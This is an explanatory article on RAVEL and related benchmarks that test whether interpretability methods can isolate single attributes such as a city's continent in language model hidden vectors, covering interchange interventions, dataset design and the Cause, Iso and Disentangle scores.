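# Benchmarks that test whether interpretability methods can separate attributes in language models

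## What the benchmark asks of a method

Interpretability research studies which of a trained neural network's internal numbers carry which information, and how they lead to the output. Language models are neural networks that continue a text piece by piece, and researchers have devised many methods for finding the part of a model that carries one concept. In *MIB*, a broad benchmark of such methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers often use ad hoc evaluations to compare a new method with older ones. A benchmark sets every method the same task and scores them all the same way.

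*RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models; Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can isolate a single attribute in a language model's internal vectors. When a model processes the word "Paris", it forms a vector in which the city's country, continent, language and other attributes are mixed together, or "entangled". The method has to find the part of the vector that carries only the continent, for example.

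### From a prompt to hidden vectors

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the token's existing vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and the next layer starts from the sum. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and predicts the token with the highest score.

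Llama 2 7B, the model Huang and colleagues used for their first comparison, has 32 layers, each of which produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. A ten-token prompt therefore produces 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers. To narrow the search, Huang and colleagues look only at the last token of the entity's name, because that token probably gathers the information about the entity. They also look only at the residual stream, because everything the attention heads and MLPs contribute has to pass through it. They call this a simplification to get baseline results, and they expect the best methods to use other tokens as well.

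In a model like Llama 2, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, which helps explain why one vector would hold so much information. In the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", the vector at "Paris" can't reflect the later words that show which fact is needed. Later tokens then draw on that vector for the relevant fact.

### Neurons, featurizers and features

Attributes would be easiest to separate if each concept had its own neuron, where a neuron is a single number in a hidden vector. But a single neuron usually takes part in representing several concepts at once, an observation that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) traces back to the 1980s. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic.

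Sometimes a change of coordinates is enough to separate the concepts, and Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. A toy network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Between input and output, it stores x₁ and x₂ in two neurons, y₁ and y₂, along axes tilted by 20 degrees.

| x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
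| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

Both inputs are fully recoverable from the neurons, but each neuron mixes the two. Suppose someone wants to change only x₂ in the case (1, 0) by copying a neuron from the case (1, 1). Copying y₁ leaves the neurons at 1.28 and −0.34. With the tilt undone, that corresponds to x₁ = 1.32 and x₂ = 0.12, so the edit has changed x₁, which should have stayed at 1, and has barely moved x₂. Copying y₂ gives x₁ = 0.68 and x₂ = 0.88, which is closer but still wrong. Turning the axes back by 20 degrees, copying the second coordinate, and then restoring the tilt keeps x₁ at exactly 1, sets x₂ to exactly 1, and flips the output from 0 to 1.

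The turn back is a featurizer, and the second coordinate is the feature for x₂. In the more general wording of Mueller and colleagues, a featurizer is an invertible function from a hidden vector of d numbers to a space with k coordinates, and a feature is a set of those coordinates. Invertibility matters because the edited vector has to go back into the model. (Sparse autoencoders, one popular kind of featurizer, satisfy this only approximately.)

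It is an open question whether a rotation is enough for a real language model, though the *linear representation hypothesis* holds that it should be. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, formalize that hypothesis as a plain sum, h = c₁ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present. They also point out that a plain sum loses order. If the concepts are just the digits, the sequence 2, 1, 7 gets the same vector as 2, 7, 1. Treating "7 in third place" as its own concept fixes this but requires a very large number of concepts. Geiger and colleagues worry that the hypothesis is too restrictive and prefer a framework that also allows non-linear featurizers and uses experiments to decide which decomposition is useful. A benchmark stated in terms of featurizers does not have to settle this disagreement, because it can test both kinds of method.

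In the toy network the tilt is known. In a trained model someone has to find it, and older work shows how little the data alone can help. Researchers in representation learning had long assumed that data such as images come from a few separate factors, like the content and position of objects. They wanted *disentangled* representations, in which a change in one factor changes one coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that learning these without supervision is impossible unless one makes assumptions about both the models and the data. For any two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to remix them so that every new coordinate depends on every old factor while the distribution of the data stays the same. A round Gaussian cloud of points, for instance,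 looks the same after a 20-degree turn. The theorem covers arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues allow that real data may have structure that the right assumptions could exploit. In their experiments with more than 12,000 models, six methods and seven data sets, however, random seeds and hyperparameters (training settings) seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and picking out the good models seemed to require labels. A follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that disentanglement metrics do not always agree. Huang and colleagues have the same aim, but they start with a trained model and labels, and they test what a part of the vector does to the output.

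### One swap, two prompts

In RAVEL, an *entity* is the thing a prompt names, such as Paris. An *attribute* is a property that every entity of that type has, such as continent, and its *value* for Paris is Europe. Given one attribute, a method must find a feature that encodes it separately from all the other attributes.

An *interchange intervention*, which many papers call activation patching, tests whether a feature carries an attribute. To test a feature that a method has found for "continent", the experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city", passes the hidden vector at "Tokyo" through the featurizer and records the values of the feature's coordinates. The experimenter then runs the model on a base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of", and featurizes the chosen layer's hidden vector at "Paris". They replace the feature's coordinates with the ones from Tokyo,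 leave the other coordinates unchanged, map the result back and let the model finish. Without the edit, the model would output "Europe". If it outputs "Asia" instead, that is evidence that the feature carries the continent.

The source prompt only mentions Tokyo, without a question about continents, so the experimenter copies information about the city rather than an answer the model has already started to produce.

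One "Asia" proves little. Overwriting the entire vector at "Paris" with the one from "Tokyo" would probably produce it as well, because the model would then go on more or less as if the prompt had named Tokyo. So the experimenter makes the same swap, with the same feature, under a different base prompt: "People in Paris speak". Now the right output is "French", exactly as if nothing had happened. "Japanese" would mean that the feature for the continent has brought the language along. (A feature that does nothing at all passes this second check and fails the first, which is why the benchmark needs both.)

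*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced a way to learn the rotation for such swaps, reports an example of the problem that the second prompt is meant to guard against. The method found a perfect match for a variable encoding lexical entailment, a relation between the meanings of words, but closer analysis showed that the representation could be decomposed into parts that encoded the identities of the words. Similarly, a feature that seems to encode a city's continent could turn out to encode which city it is.

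The same test works for concepts that are steps in a calculation. Mueller and colleagues use 17 + 25 as a base prompt and 30 + 47 as a source. Only the first sum carries a one. If a method has found the feature for the carry, setting that feature to its value from the source should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes an open competition that uses this test. Entrants upload a featurizer and a location in the model, and the organizers intervene and check how the model's behaviour changes.

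### The definition

Huang and colleagues write the interchange intervention as

II(M, F, x, x′) = τ( M[F ← GetFeature(M(x′), F)](x) )

Here M is the language model, F the feature, x the base prompt and x′ the source prompt. M(x′) is the model's complete state, including every hidden vector, when it processes the source prompt. GetFeature(M(x′), F) is the feature's value in that state, which in the example is Tokyo's coordinates. The arrow fixes F at that value, so the expression inside the outer parentheses is a run of the model on the base prompt with one feature held at its source value. τ picks out the token that the model predicts, so the whole expression is a single token. If the continent feature is correct, that token is "Asia" for the first base prompt and "French" for the second.

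The arrow hides the trip through the featurizer. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, spell it out for linear featurizers. With R for the featurizer, h for the base vector and h′ for the source vector, the new vector is

R⁻¹( (I − D) R(h) + D R(h′) )

where I is the identity matrix and D is a matrix with ones on the diagonal at the feature's coordinates and zeros everywhere else. The first term keeps what belongs to Paris, and the second brings in what the feature takes from Tokyo.

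### Why the values come from a real prompt

An experimenter could also invent a value for the feature, add noise, or set it to a constant. Huang and colleagues object that most conceivable interventions put the model into states that no input ever produces, where its behaviour may have little to do with how it normally works. An experimenter who takes coordinates from a Tokyo prompt also knows what the output ought to be, because Tokyo is in Asia, whereas invented coordinates come with no such label. Similarly, in Geiger and colleagues' theory, a setting of the network's internal variables has a high-level meaning only if some input produces it.

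Using real source values reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the copied values are combined with values from a different state. Grant and colleagues show this with a two-number vector whose natural states all lie within a disc of radius r. If the source state is at the right-hand edge, (r, 0), and the base state is at the top, (0, r), copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (r, r). This point is about 1.41r from the centre, well outside the disc. Something similar happens for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured three common kinds of intervention on real networks, including swaps in a learned subspace, and found that all three moved the edited vectors away from the natural distribution.

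RAVEL's interventions seem to give the model combinations of attributes that no prompt about a real city would. For example, a perfect continent swap places Paris in Asia and leaves its other attributes unchanged.

How much a departure from natural activations matters depends on the claim. Some departures are harmless. For example, if the next weight matrix W sends the stray component v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh and the computation is unchanged. Others are harmful because the edited vector activates pathways that natural inputs do not, and these can produce the expected output through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use. Grant and colleagues constructed synthetic examples of this, but they note that a departure does not by itself make a method invalid. In RAVEL, the output "Asia" is therefore good evidence about the feature but weaker evidence about the mechanism that normally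 leads from "Paris" to "Europe".

### What is known and what is not

Zhang and McCoy ask separately which concepts a network's representations encode and in what structure. RAVEL has firm answers about the concepts, because the facts about its entities are a matter of record and Huang and colleagues generally restrict the test to facts the model gets right. These facts determine the output that a correct feature should produce for any pair of prompts. The answer should be the source entity's value if the base prompt is about the attribute under test, and should remain the base entity's value if the prompt is about another attribute.

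No one knows which coordinates of Llama 2's vector for "Paris" hold the continent, or whether any set of coordinates holds the continent and nothing else. Huang and colleagues say that they do not know in advance how far a model's attributes can be separated, and that a perfect feature may not exist. (Other benchmarks use networks whose mechanism is known because someone built it in.) A low result may therefore mean that the method missed a clean feature or that the model does not have one. Comparisons between methods are safer, because if one method separates two attributes in a given model, another method's failure to do so can't be due to the model.

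RAVEL tests at least three of the four demands that Huang and colleagues make of an interpretability method. The method's account should be *causal*, meaning that it describes how components of the model affect the output, and swaps test this directly. It should be *generalizable*, so RAVEL tests features on entities or prompt templates that were not in the method's training data. It should also *isolate individual concepts*, which RAVEL tests with prompts like "People in Paris speak".

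The remaining requirement is that a method be *faithful*, meaning that it accurately represents the model it explains. This is the hardest to check, because there is no known correct description of the model to compare the explanation with. Huang and colleagues argue that a method will have to be faithful to the model's underlying structure to succeed, and that among faithful methods one can prefer those that disentangle more. The first claim is more doubtful, because a method that learns its feature by training on the desired outputs might find a swap that produces "Asia" and "French" through one of the idle pathways that Grant and colleagues describe. No one could detect this from the output tokens alone.

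## Choosing entities, attributes, prompts and data splits

A benchmark needs thousands of facts like the few used in the swap from Tokyo to Paris, such as each city's continent. The facts must be arranged so that an experimenter can work out the right answer for any pair of prompts without checking each pair by hand. Huang and colleagues collected such facts for RAVEL, and several later tests reuse their data or copy their design.

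### Entities and facts

Huang and colleagues chose five entity types from existing collections, including the Relations Dataset and RippleEdits. They looked for types that might have thousands of members.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | continent, country, language, timezone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | field of the prize, year of the award, year of birth, country of birth, gender |
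| Verb | 986 | 60 | definition, pronunciation, past tense, third-person singular |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | colour, texture, size, category (such as plant or animal) |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | duties, industry, place of work, gender bias |

All the questions about cities make sense for any city, but such shared questions are harder to find when the entities are more varied. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, 2026) introduces MIOE, a dataset modelled on RAVEL in which a method has to change the class the model assigns to an entity. The entities come from 54 classes. Classes such as airports and proteins have few attributes in common, so each class has its own attributes, seven on average.

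RAVEL's facts come from public sources, including a table of cities and time zones, dictionaries of pronunciations and verb forms, the official list of Nobel prizes, and the website of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Zhang and colleagues queried Wikidata, a public database, and compared the values with Wikipedia's information boxes where they could. They resolved conflicts by hand and avoided attributes that change often, since a model may give an answer that was right when its training data was written but is now outdated.

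Some of RAVEL's attributes have no reference value. One is "gender bias", the gender of the pronoun that the model is more likely to produce after a prompt such as "The nurse left early because". For this attribute, Huang and colleagues checked only that the gender was consistent across a set of prompts.

Entities that share a name also cause trouble, because the model receives only the name. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL* shows a typical record: Seattle, North America, United States, English, latitude 48, longitude −122, timezone America/Los_Angeles. The card lists 4,137 such records across the training, validation and test sets but only 3,552 cities. Cities that share a name probably account for the difference, because each record also has an ID that lets experimenters tell entities apart.

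### Attributes that overlap in different ways

A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Timezone and country are linked more loosely. For example, UTC+5:30 suggests India, but Sri Lanka also uses it. Latitude and longitude are the least correlated of these pairs, according to Huang and colleagues, but their answers look alike because both are numbers in the same format.

These differences matter because each pair can expose a different mistake. Suppose a method is looking for the continent and finds a feature that really carries the country. A swap from Tokyo will correctly produce "Asia", and only a question about the country will reveal that France has become Japan. With timezone and country, a method that relies on correlations in its training data may pick up one attribute when it should find the other. With latitude and longitude the risk is a feature for something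 like "the number to print next", which would affect both. (This pair proved one of the hardest to separate.)

Verbs are an extreme case because each of the 986 verbs has its own definition, past tense, pronunciation and third-person form, so any one of these values identifies the verb. A feature for the past tense would have to differ for every verb without encoding which verb it is, and it isn't obvious that a model would store such a feature.

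### A city in Japan and in Europe

If an experimenter copies the country feature from Tokyo into Paris, the correct answer in RAVEL changes to "Japan" for the country but stays "Europe" for the continent, although no city could be in both. One can object that a model that knows geography well should answer "Asia" for the continent, and that the benchmark penalizes it for being consistent.

Attributes other than continent have the same problem. *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on sparse autoencoders, illustrates RAVEL with an example in which Paris is in Japan but its language is still French. Changing only Paris's latitude to Tokyo's would put it in northern Algeria. In MIOE, a successful swap from Australia makes the model call Amsterdam a country but still place it in the Netherlands.

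The benchmark tests whether the model stores two attributes separately, not whether its beliefs are consistent. Changing a city's country while leaving its continent unchanged describes an impossible city, but it shows that the two attributes are stored separately. If the test accepted only consistent combinations, such as "Japan" with "Asia", a feature that carried the city's whole identity would pass.

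Huang and colleagues contrast RAVEL with RippleEdits and MQuAKE, two benchmarks for editing facts in a model, which take into account what one attribute entails about another. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, then "Asia" is the desirable answer for its continent, unlike in RAVEL.

The reply assumes that the model reads the continent directly from the vector at "Paris". If a later layer derived the continent from the country instead, even a perfect country feature would produce "Asia", and the method would lose points for a step in the model's own computation. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested this pair of attributes in a small OpenAI model from 2019. In the early layers, a learned subspace changed the country and preserved the continent, each in more than 90% of tests. So a model can be made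 to place a city in an Asian country but still in Europe, although the subspace was trained to produce that outcome, on the same forty cities used in the test.

### Prompts

An attribute prompt names an entity and has the model supply one of its attributes, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Huang and colleagues wrote templates with a gap for the entity's name, some as ordinary sentences and some in JSON, a structured data format common in training data. Some templates begin with a worked example, such as "Toronto is in Canada".

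The template can change the form of the right answer. Gender has four values in the laureate data ("his", "male", "female" and "her") because some templates need a pronoun and others an adjective. Some timezone templates need a name like Asia/Shanghai and others an offset from UTC. Worked examples also need checking, because one published sample puts Los Angeles in the zone America/Santiago, apparently by mistake.

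An entity prompt mentions the entity without asking for any of the attributes. Huang and colleagues sampled these prompts from Wikipedia and used them as source prompts alongside the attribute prompts. Entity prompts place the name in a more natural context, but a sentence written about Seattle usually fits only Seattle, so the dataset records which entity each prompt belongs to.

The pairing of prompts also matters. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling of source prompts can leave out crucial cases. In their version of RAVEL, which covers the country, continent and language of cities, half the source prompts ask about a different attribute from the base prompt, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences. This precaution is useful because they also test swaps at the prompt's last token, where the model has already read the question. If both prompts asked about the continent, a method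 could copy the finished answer "Asia" from that token.

They also make half of the base prompts ask about the attribute under test. Without this balancing, only about one prompt in six would, because there are six attributes. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) goes further in training and samples pairs about a city's language and pairs about the other five attributes at a ratio of 5:1.

### Two ways to split the data

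RAVEL has two data splits for testing whether a feature generalizes. In the entity split, Huang and colleagues randomly assign 50% of the entities to training, 25% to development (used to choose settings such as the size of the feature) and 25% to testing, with the same templates in all three sets. In the context split, they divide the templates in the same proportions and use the same entities in all three sets.

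In the context split, a new template gives the method a new vector only if it has text before the name, as templates with worked examples do. Later words can't affect the vector at the name, so "Paris is in the continent of" and "Paris is a city in the country of" produce the same vector at "Paris". This makes the split less demanding than it sounds, but it still tests whether the model uses the edited vector correctly when the question is worded differently.

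A third option is to split the pairs of entities. Chaudhary and Geiger formed 1,600 interventions per attribute from their forty cities and put 70% in training, 10% in validation and 20% in the test set, so nearly every test city also appears in a training pair. They chose this split to give sparse autoencoders the best chance of succeeding, but it favours any method that can memorize forty cities. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026), which adapts RAVEL for a different kind of feature learning, uses an 80/10/10 split and keeps the entities separate where applicable.

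### How many values an attribute has

Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an attribute's value from a hidden vector. They took the vectors from layer 7 of Llama 2 7B, at the last token of the entity's name, and measured the probes' accuracy on the development sets.

| Attribute | Distinct values | Accuracy on unseen entities | Accuracy on unseen templates |
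|---|---|---|---|
| Continent (city) | 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Field (laureate) | 7 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Country (city) | 158 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Language (city) | 159 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Colour (object) | 12 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Latitude (city) | 122 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Longitude (city) | 317 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Award year (laureate) | 118 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Past tense (verb) | 986 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The zero for past tense follows almost directly from the set-up. A classifier can only choose among the answers it saw in training. Every verb has its own past tense, so the right answer for a new verb is almost never among them. The zero is therefore weak evidence about the model, which easily forms the past tense of these verbs.

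Longitude has a milder version of the same problem. RAVEL averages about 592 cities per continent but only 11 per longitude, and an ordinary classifier treats 12 and 13 degrees as no more alike than 12 and 150. The number of values explains only part of the difference, since probes do much better on country, with 158 values, than on the colour of objects, with 12. The accuracies also aren't directly comparable, because guessing is right more often when there are few values. The texture of an object is either soft or hard, so the probe's 0.75 on unseen objects is less impressive than its 0.78 on countries.

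On unseen templates, the probes' accuracy is at least 0.99 for every attribute, including past tense and longitude. All the entities appear in the training data, so a probe can learn to identify the city a vector represents and output the longitude paired with that city in training. A feature that encodes only the city's identity could support this. High accuracy on the context split is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the attribute itself.

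An interchange intervention does not need a list of values, because it copies whatever the source vector contains and the model then processes it. In principle, it can work even for a past tense that never occurred in training. But a method that uses a classifier to choose its feature is still limited by the classifier's list of values.

*Gradients for Interventions* avoids rare values by keeping only the three most frequent ones for each attribute, with equal numbers of entities. This makes the classes easy to learn and stops a method from scoring well by always naming the most common value, but it leaves untested whether a feature works for the other 155 countries. When there are few values, the base and source entities also often share one. If both cities are in Europe, the right answer is "Europe" before and after the swap, so a feature that does nothing passes. With six equally common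 continents, this would happen in one random pair out of six. Zhang and colleagues prevent this for the attribute under test by requiring the two entities to belong to different classes.

### Keeping only what the model knows

Huang and colleagues concentrate on facts that the model gets right, partly to avoid counting successful interventions as failures. If a model wrongly placed Perth in New Zealand, copying a perfect country feature from Perth into Paris would produce "New Zealand", but the reference answer would be "Australia". They also want to explain why models succeed, and they don't want the comparison to depend on how different methods handle wrong predictions.

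For Llama 2 7B, RAVEL kept the entities with the highest accuracy over all templates and the templates with the highest accuracy over all entities. That left 800 cities, 600 laureates, 600 verbs, 400 objects and 400 occupations, or 2,800 of the original 6,828 entities. *AbsTopK* gives RAVEL's size as 400 to 800 entities per type, which matches this reduced version. The model's accuracy on the remaining prompts is between 94.3% and 97.1%, depending on the entity type. Mueller and colleagues are stricter and drop every example in which the model gets the base prompt or a source prompt wrong.

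The filter depends on what counts as a right answer. Huang and colleagues accept a latitude or longitude within two degrees of the reference, allow variant transcriptions of a pronunciation, and judge definitions and occupational duties by hand. MIOE lists accepted answers, about 2 per attribute for individual entities and 17 for classes of things. Accepting more answers avoids penalizing synonyms, but with 17 of them, an intervention could change the model's answer to another accepted one and appear to have preserved the original.

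Filtering also gives each model a different test set. It leaves 800 cities for Llama 2 7B. For GPT-2 small, Chaudhary and Geiger put five worked examples in each prompt, kept the cities whose country and continent the model gave correctly, dropped those with names longer than one token, and had 40 left. A difference in score between the two models could therefore be due to the cities as much as to the models. The remaining cities are also likely to be well known, and a feature that works for them may not work for obscure ones.

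Filtering can also remove questions unevenly within one test. Before filtering, the two Qwen3 models in the MIOE study named an entity's class or a class's parent correctly about 87 to 95% of the time, but answered only 59 to 69% of the questions about other attributes correctly. The filter therefore removes far more of the questions that check whether other attributes stay the same, and probably the harder ones. Zhang and colleagues had already tried to limit such losses by avoiding very obscure subjects, using the number of Wikidata statements about an entity as a guide.

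Finally, a filtered benchmark provides no information about the model's mistakes, because the filter removes the examples the model gets wrong. A model might give the wrong language for a city because it confuses language with country, and interpretability researchers would want to find that kind of entanglement. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining such failures as a possible extension.

### A checklist for building a dataset

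| Choice | Fault if made badly |
|---|---|
| Entity names | Two places share a name, and the model answers about the wrong one. |
| Source of facts | An outdated or disputed value turns a correct answer into an error. |
| Related attributes | If all attributes are unrelated, a feature that carries too much can go unnoticed. |
| Worked examples in prompts | A false or badly formatted example pushes the model towards wrong answers. |
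| Source prompts | If they ask the same question as the base prompt, a method can copy the answer instead of the attribute. |
| Pairs of entities | If both have the same value, a feature that does nothing passes. |
| Balance of questions | If few prompts ask about the attribute under test, leaving the model alone looks like success. |
| Data split | If the test entities also occur in training, a method can memorize them. |
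| Number of values | With one value per entity, a classifier cannot learn the attribute; with two or three, guessing does well. |
| Accepted answers | A narrow set rejects synonyms, and a wide one hides real changes. |
| Filtering | A loose filter blames the method for the model's errors; a strict one leaves a small set of familiar entities. |

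## Scoring an intervention

Every swap in RAVEL produces one predicted token, which is either right or wrong. Huang and colleagues score the prompts about the target attribute separately from the prompts about other attributes, then average the two scores.

### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Let A be the target attribute, F the feature that a method has found for it, E the base entity and E′ the source entity. A(E′) is the source entity's value for the attribute, such as "Asia" for Tokyo. The *Cause score* is

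Cause = share of pairs (x, x′) for which II(M, F, x, x′) = A(E′)

where the base prompt x asks about A. The *Iso score*, short for isolation, uses base prompts x* about each of the other attributes A*. With k attributes in total, it is

Iso = 1/(k − 1) × Σ [ share of pairs (x*, x′) for which II(M, F, x*, x′) = A*(E) ]

where the sum runs over the k − 1 other attributes. The *Disentangle score* is the plain average of the two:

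Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

Suppose cities have four attributes, and an experimenter tests a continent feature on 100 prompts about the continent and 100 about each of the other three attributes. The model gives the source city's continent on 60 of the first 100 prompts and still gives the base city's value on 270 of the other 300. Cause is then 0.60, Iso is 0.90, and Disentangle, their average, is 0.75. Pooling all the prompts would give a higher score of 330 out of 400, or 0.825, because three quarters of them test isolation.

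Iso averages the share of unchanged answers over attributes, so each attribute counts equally however many prompts it has. Suppose the 300 other prompts were 200 about the language, 50 about the country and 50 about the timezone, with 195, 30 and 45 answers unchanged. The total is still 270 out of 300, or 0.90, but the three shares are 0.975, 0.60 and 0.90, so Iso drops to 0.825.

The score for an entity type is the average Disentangle score over its attributes. *SAEBench* (2025) and *C²R* (2026) average the same two scores that Disentangle does. *SAEBench* is a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained without concept labels to rewrite a hidden vector as a few active units out of many. *C²R* proposes a new way to train them. Mueller and colleagues report a single accuracy, which is close to the average of those two scores because half of their base prompts ask about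 the target attribute.

### What doing nothing earns

If an experimenter makes no edit, the model keeps answering "Europe" and "French" for Paris, so Cause is near 0. Iso equals the model's accuracy on the filtered data (94.3% to 97.1%), which puts the baseline Disentangle score between 0.47 and 0.49.

Replacing the whole vector would ideally give a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0, which again averages to 0.5. Choosing at random before each test whether to replace everything or nothing would also average 0.5. The useful part of the scale therefore starts around 0.5, and the 0.75 in the worked example is only halfway between no separation and perfect separation.

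Huang and colleagues report a score of 40.5% on unseen entities for full replacement, but they give no score for an unedited run. Chaudhary and Geiger plot an "empty intervention" next to their results. With sparse autoencoders, even an empty swap changes the vector, because the vector still passes through the autoencoder. With one of the autoencoders Chaudhary and Geiger tested on GPT-2 small, the model kept only about half of its knowledge of the cities after this step. An unedited run and a run with an empty swap are therefore different baselines, and the gap between their scores measures the damage done by the autoencoder.

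### When the two entities share a value

If the base and source entities in a pair have the same value for the target attribute, a model can give the right answer without any intervention. If p is the fraction of such pairs, an unedited model that knows all the facts has a Cause score of p and a Disentangle score of (1 + p)/2. With random pairs, p is the sum of the squared frequencies of the values, so it is at least 1 divided by the number of values. The unedited model's Disentangle score would be 0.58 with six equally common continents and 0.75 with two equally common textures.

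In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) measured something close to this baseline on the Mueller version of RAVEL. They swapped a random subspace, which should have little effect, in two models. The swaps scored 61 to 62% for continent, 55 to 57% for language and 50 to 51% for country. If they changed no answers, these scores imply that about 23% of the test pairs share a continent, 12% share a language and almost none share a country, which is plausible for cities around the world.

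These baselines affect how to interpret the other scores, because the layer with the highest score can be one where the intervention has no effect. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the two models, copying the entire vector scores 48% for the continent on average over the layers but 62% at its best layer, the same as the random subspace. At that layer the swap probably does nothing, because the model has already copied the relevant information from the city's vector to later tokens.

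Huang and colleagues do not say whether they drop pairs in which the base and source have the same value. A copy of the README from RAVEL's code repository, on the software index ecosyste.ms, includes one full test pair. In the base prompt, the model must name Tokyo's country after a worked example about Rome. The source text is "in what is now southern Vancouver". The pair's label is "Japan" when the swap should leave the answer unchanged and "Canada" when the swap should change it. The README does not cover pairs whose two labels are the same.

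The published scores suggest that, when computing Cause, Huang and colleagues exclude pairs whose two entities share the same value. The size of a physical object has four possible values (mm, cm, m and km), so with random pairs a method that changed nothing would get a Cause score of at least 25%. Binary masking, which learns which neurons to swap, has a Cause score of only 2.0% on size for unseen objects, and it leaves 98.0% of answers about other attributes unchanged.

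On texture, however, the same method has an Iso score of 97.7% and a Cause score of 30.0%. Random pairs would have given a Cause score of at least 50%, so equal pairs are probably missing here as well and don't explain the 30%. Texture is either soft or hard. If the base object is soft and the source object is hard, every wrong answer of "hard" counts as a success, whether the model was already mistaken about the object or the edit merely disrupted the model. Size has four values, so a wrong answer about size matches the source much less often.

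The sparse autoencoder works quite differently but scores almost the same on texture, at 95.3% and 29.0%. Much of the 30% therefore probably comes from the test, though some of it may be a real effect. No method scores above 49.0% on this attribute for unseen objects, so the real range is closer to 30% to 49% than 0% to 49%.

Iso can also rise when two entities share a value for an attribute, which helps features that carry information about more than the target attribute. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most, worked best for most attributes when Huang and colleagues swapped as many of these directions as they allowed. For Nobel laureates, its Iso scores on unseen entities are between 22.4% and 30.8% for four of the attributes but only 4.3% for gender, probably because most laureates are men. When gender is one of the attributes that should stay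 the same, swapping one laureate for another usually leaves it unchanged even if the swapped feature carries gender. Iso doesn't include these easy successes when gender is the target.

Chaudhary and Geiger's results may contain a bigger example. They ran 1,600 interventions per attribute, which is 40 × 40 and suggests that they paired each of 40 cities with every city, including itself. In layer 1, the mask for the country swaps 89% of the neurons, and the model then gives the wanted answer on 96% of country questions and 46% of continent questions. The mask for the continent swaps 12% of the neurons, and the model gives the wanted answer on 97% of country questions and 48% of continent questions. The first mask replaces nearly everything and the second changes little, yet their Disentangle scores are 71 and 72. If slightly under half of the pairs share a continent, swapping all of the neurons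 or none of them would score about the same. The scores would then be no evidence that neurons separate the two attributes.

### Where the plain average misleads

A feature that changes almost nothing can get the same Disentangle score as one that changes the target attribute and the other attributes about half the time. The table below uses Huang and colleagues' scores on unseen entities, in percent. They publish Iso, Cause and Disentangle, which is the plain average of the two. The last two columns are new calculations from their figures. The harmonic mean of two scores a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which stays low if either score is low.

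| Entities and method | Iso | Cause | Plain average | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, sparse autoencoder | 81.9 | 23.7 | 52.8 | 36.8 | 23.7 |
| Cities, adversarial probe | 51.6 | 46.2 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 46.2 |
| Cities, DAS | 51.3 | 73.0 | 62.1 | 60.3 | 51.3 |
| Cities, MDBM | 63.8 | 59.9 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 59.9 |
| Cities, MDAS | 89.8 | 57.1 | 73.4 | 69.8 | 57.1 |
| Verbs, MDAS | 90.2 | 8.8 | 49.5 | 16.0 | 8.8 |

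The adversarial probe searches for the subspace a classifier needs to predict the attribute. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace that produces the wanted change when its values are swapped. MDBM and MDAS are versions of masking and DAS, respectively, that are also trained to keep the other attributes unchanged.

For cities, the sparse autoencoder scores nearly four points above the probe on the plain average but twelve points below it on the harmonic mean. Most of the autoencoder's score comes from leaving the model's outputs unchanged. Its feature for language, for example, has an Iso score of 91.8% and a Cause score of 5.0%. DAS and MDBM also switch order, although their plain averages are almost equal.

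MDAS has the highest overall score in the comparison, but the last row shows that its features change the target attribute less than 9% of the time on unseen verbs. Llama 2 7B answers 95.1% of the verb prompts correctly, so making no edit would score about 47.6, compared with 49.5 for MDAS.

The recalculated rankings apply the harmonic mean to features whose size Huang and colleagues chose by the Disentangle score on the development data. If they had chosen the sizes by the harmonic mean, the sparse autoencoder might have ended up with larger features, less isolation and more effect. The table therefore doesn't show which method would rank highest if the harmonic mean were also used to choose the features.

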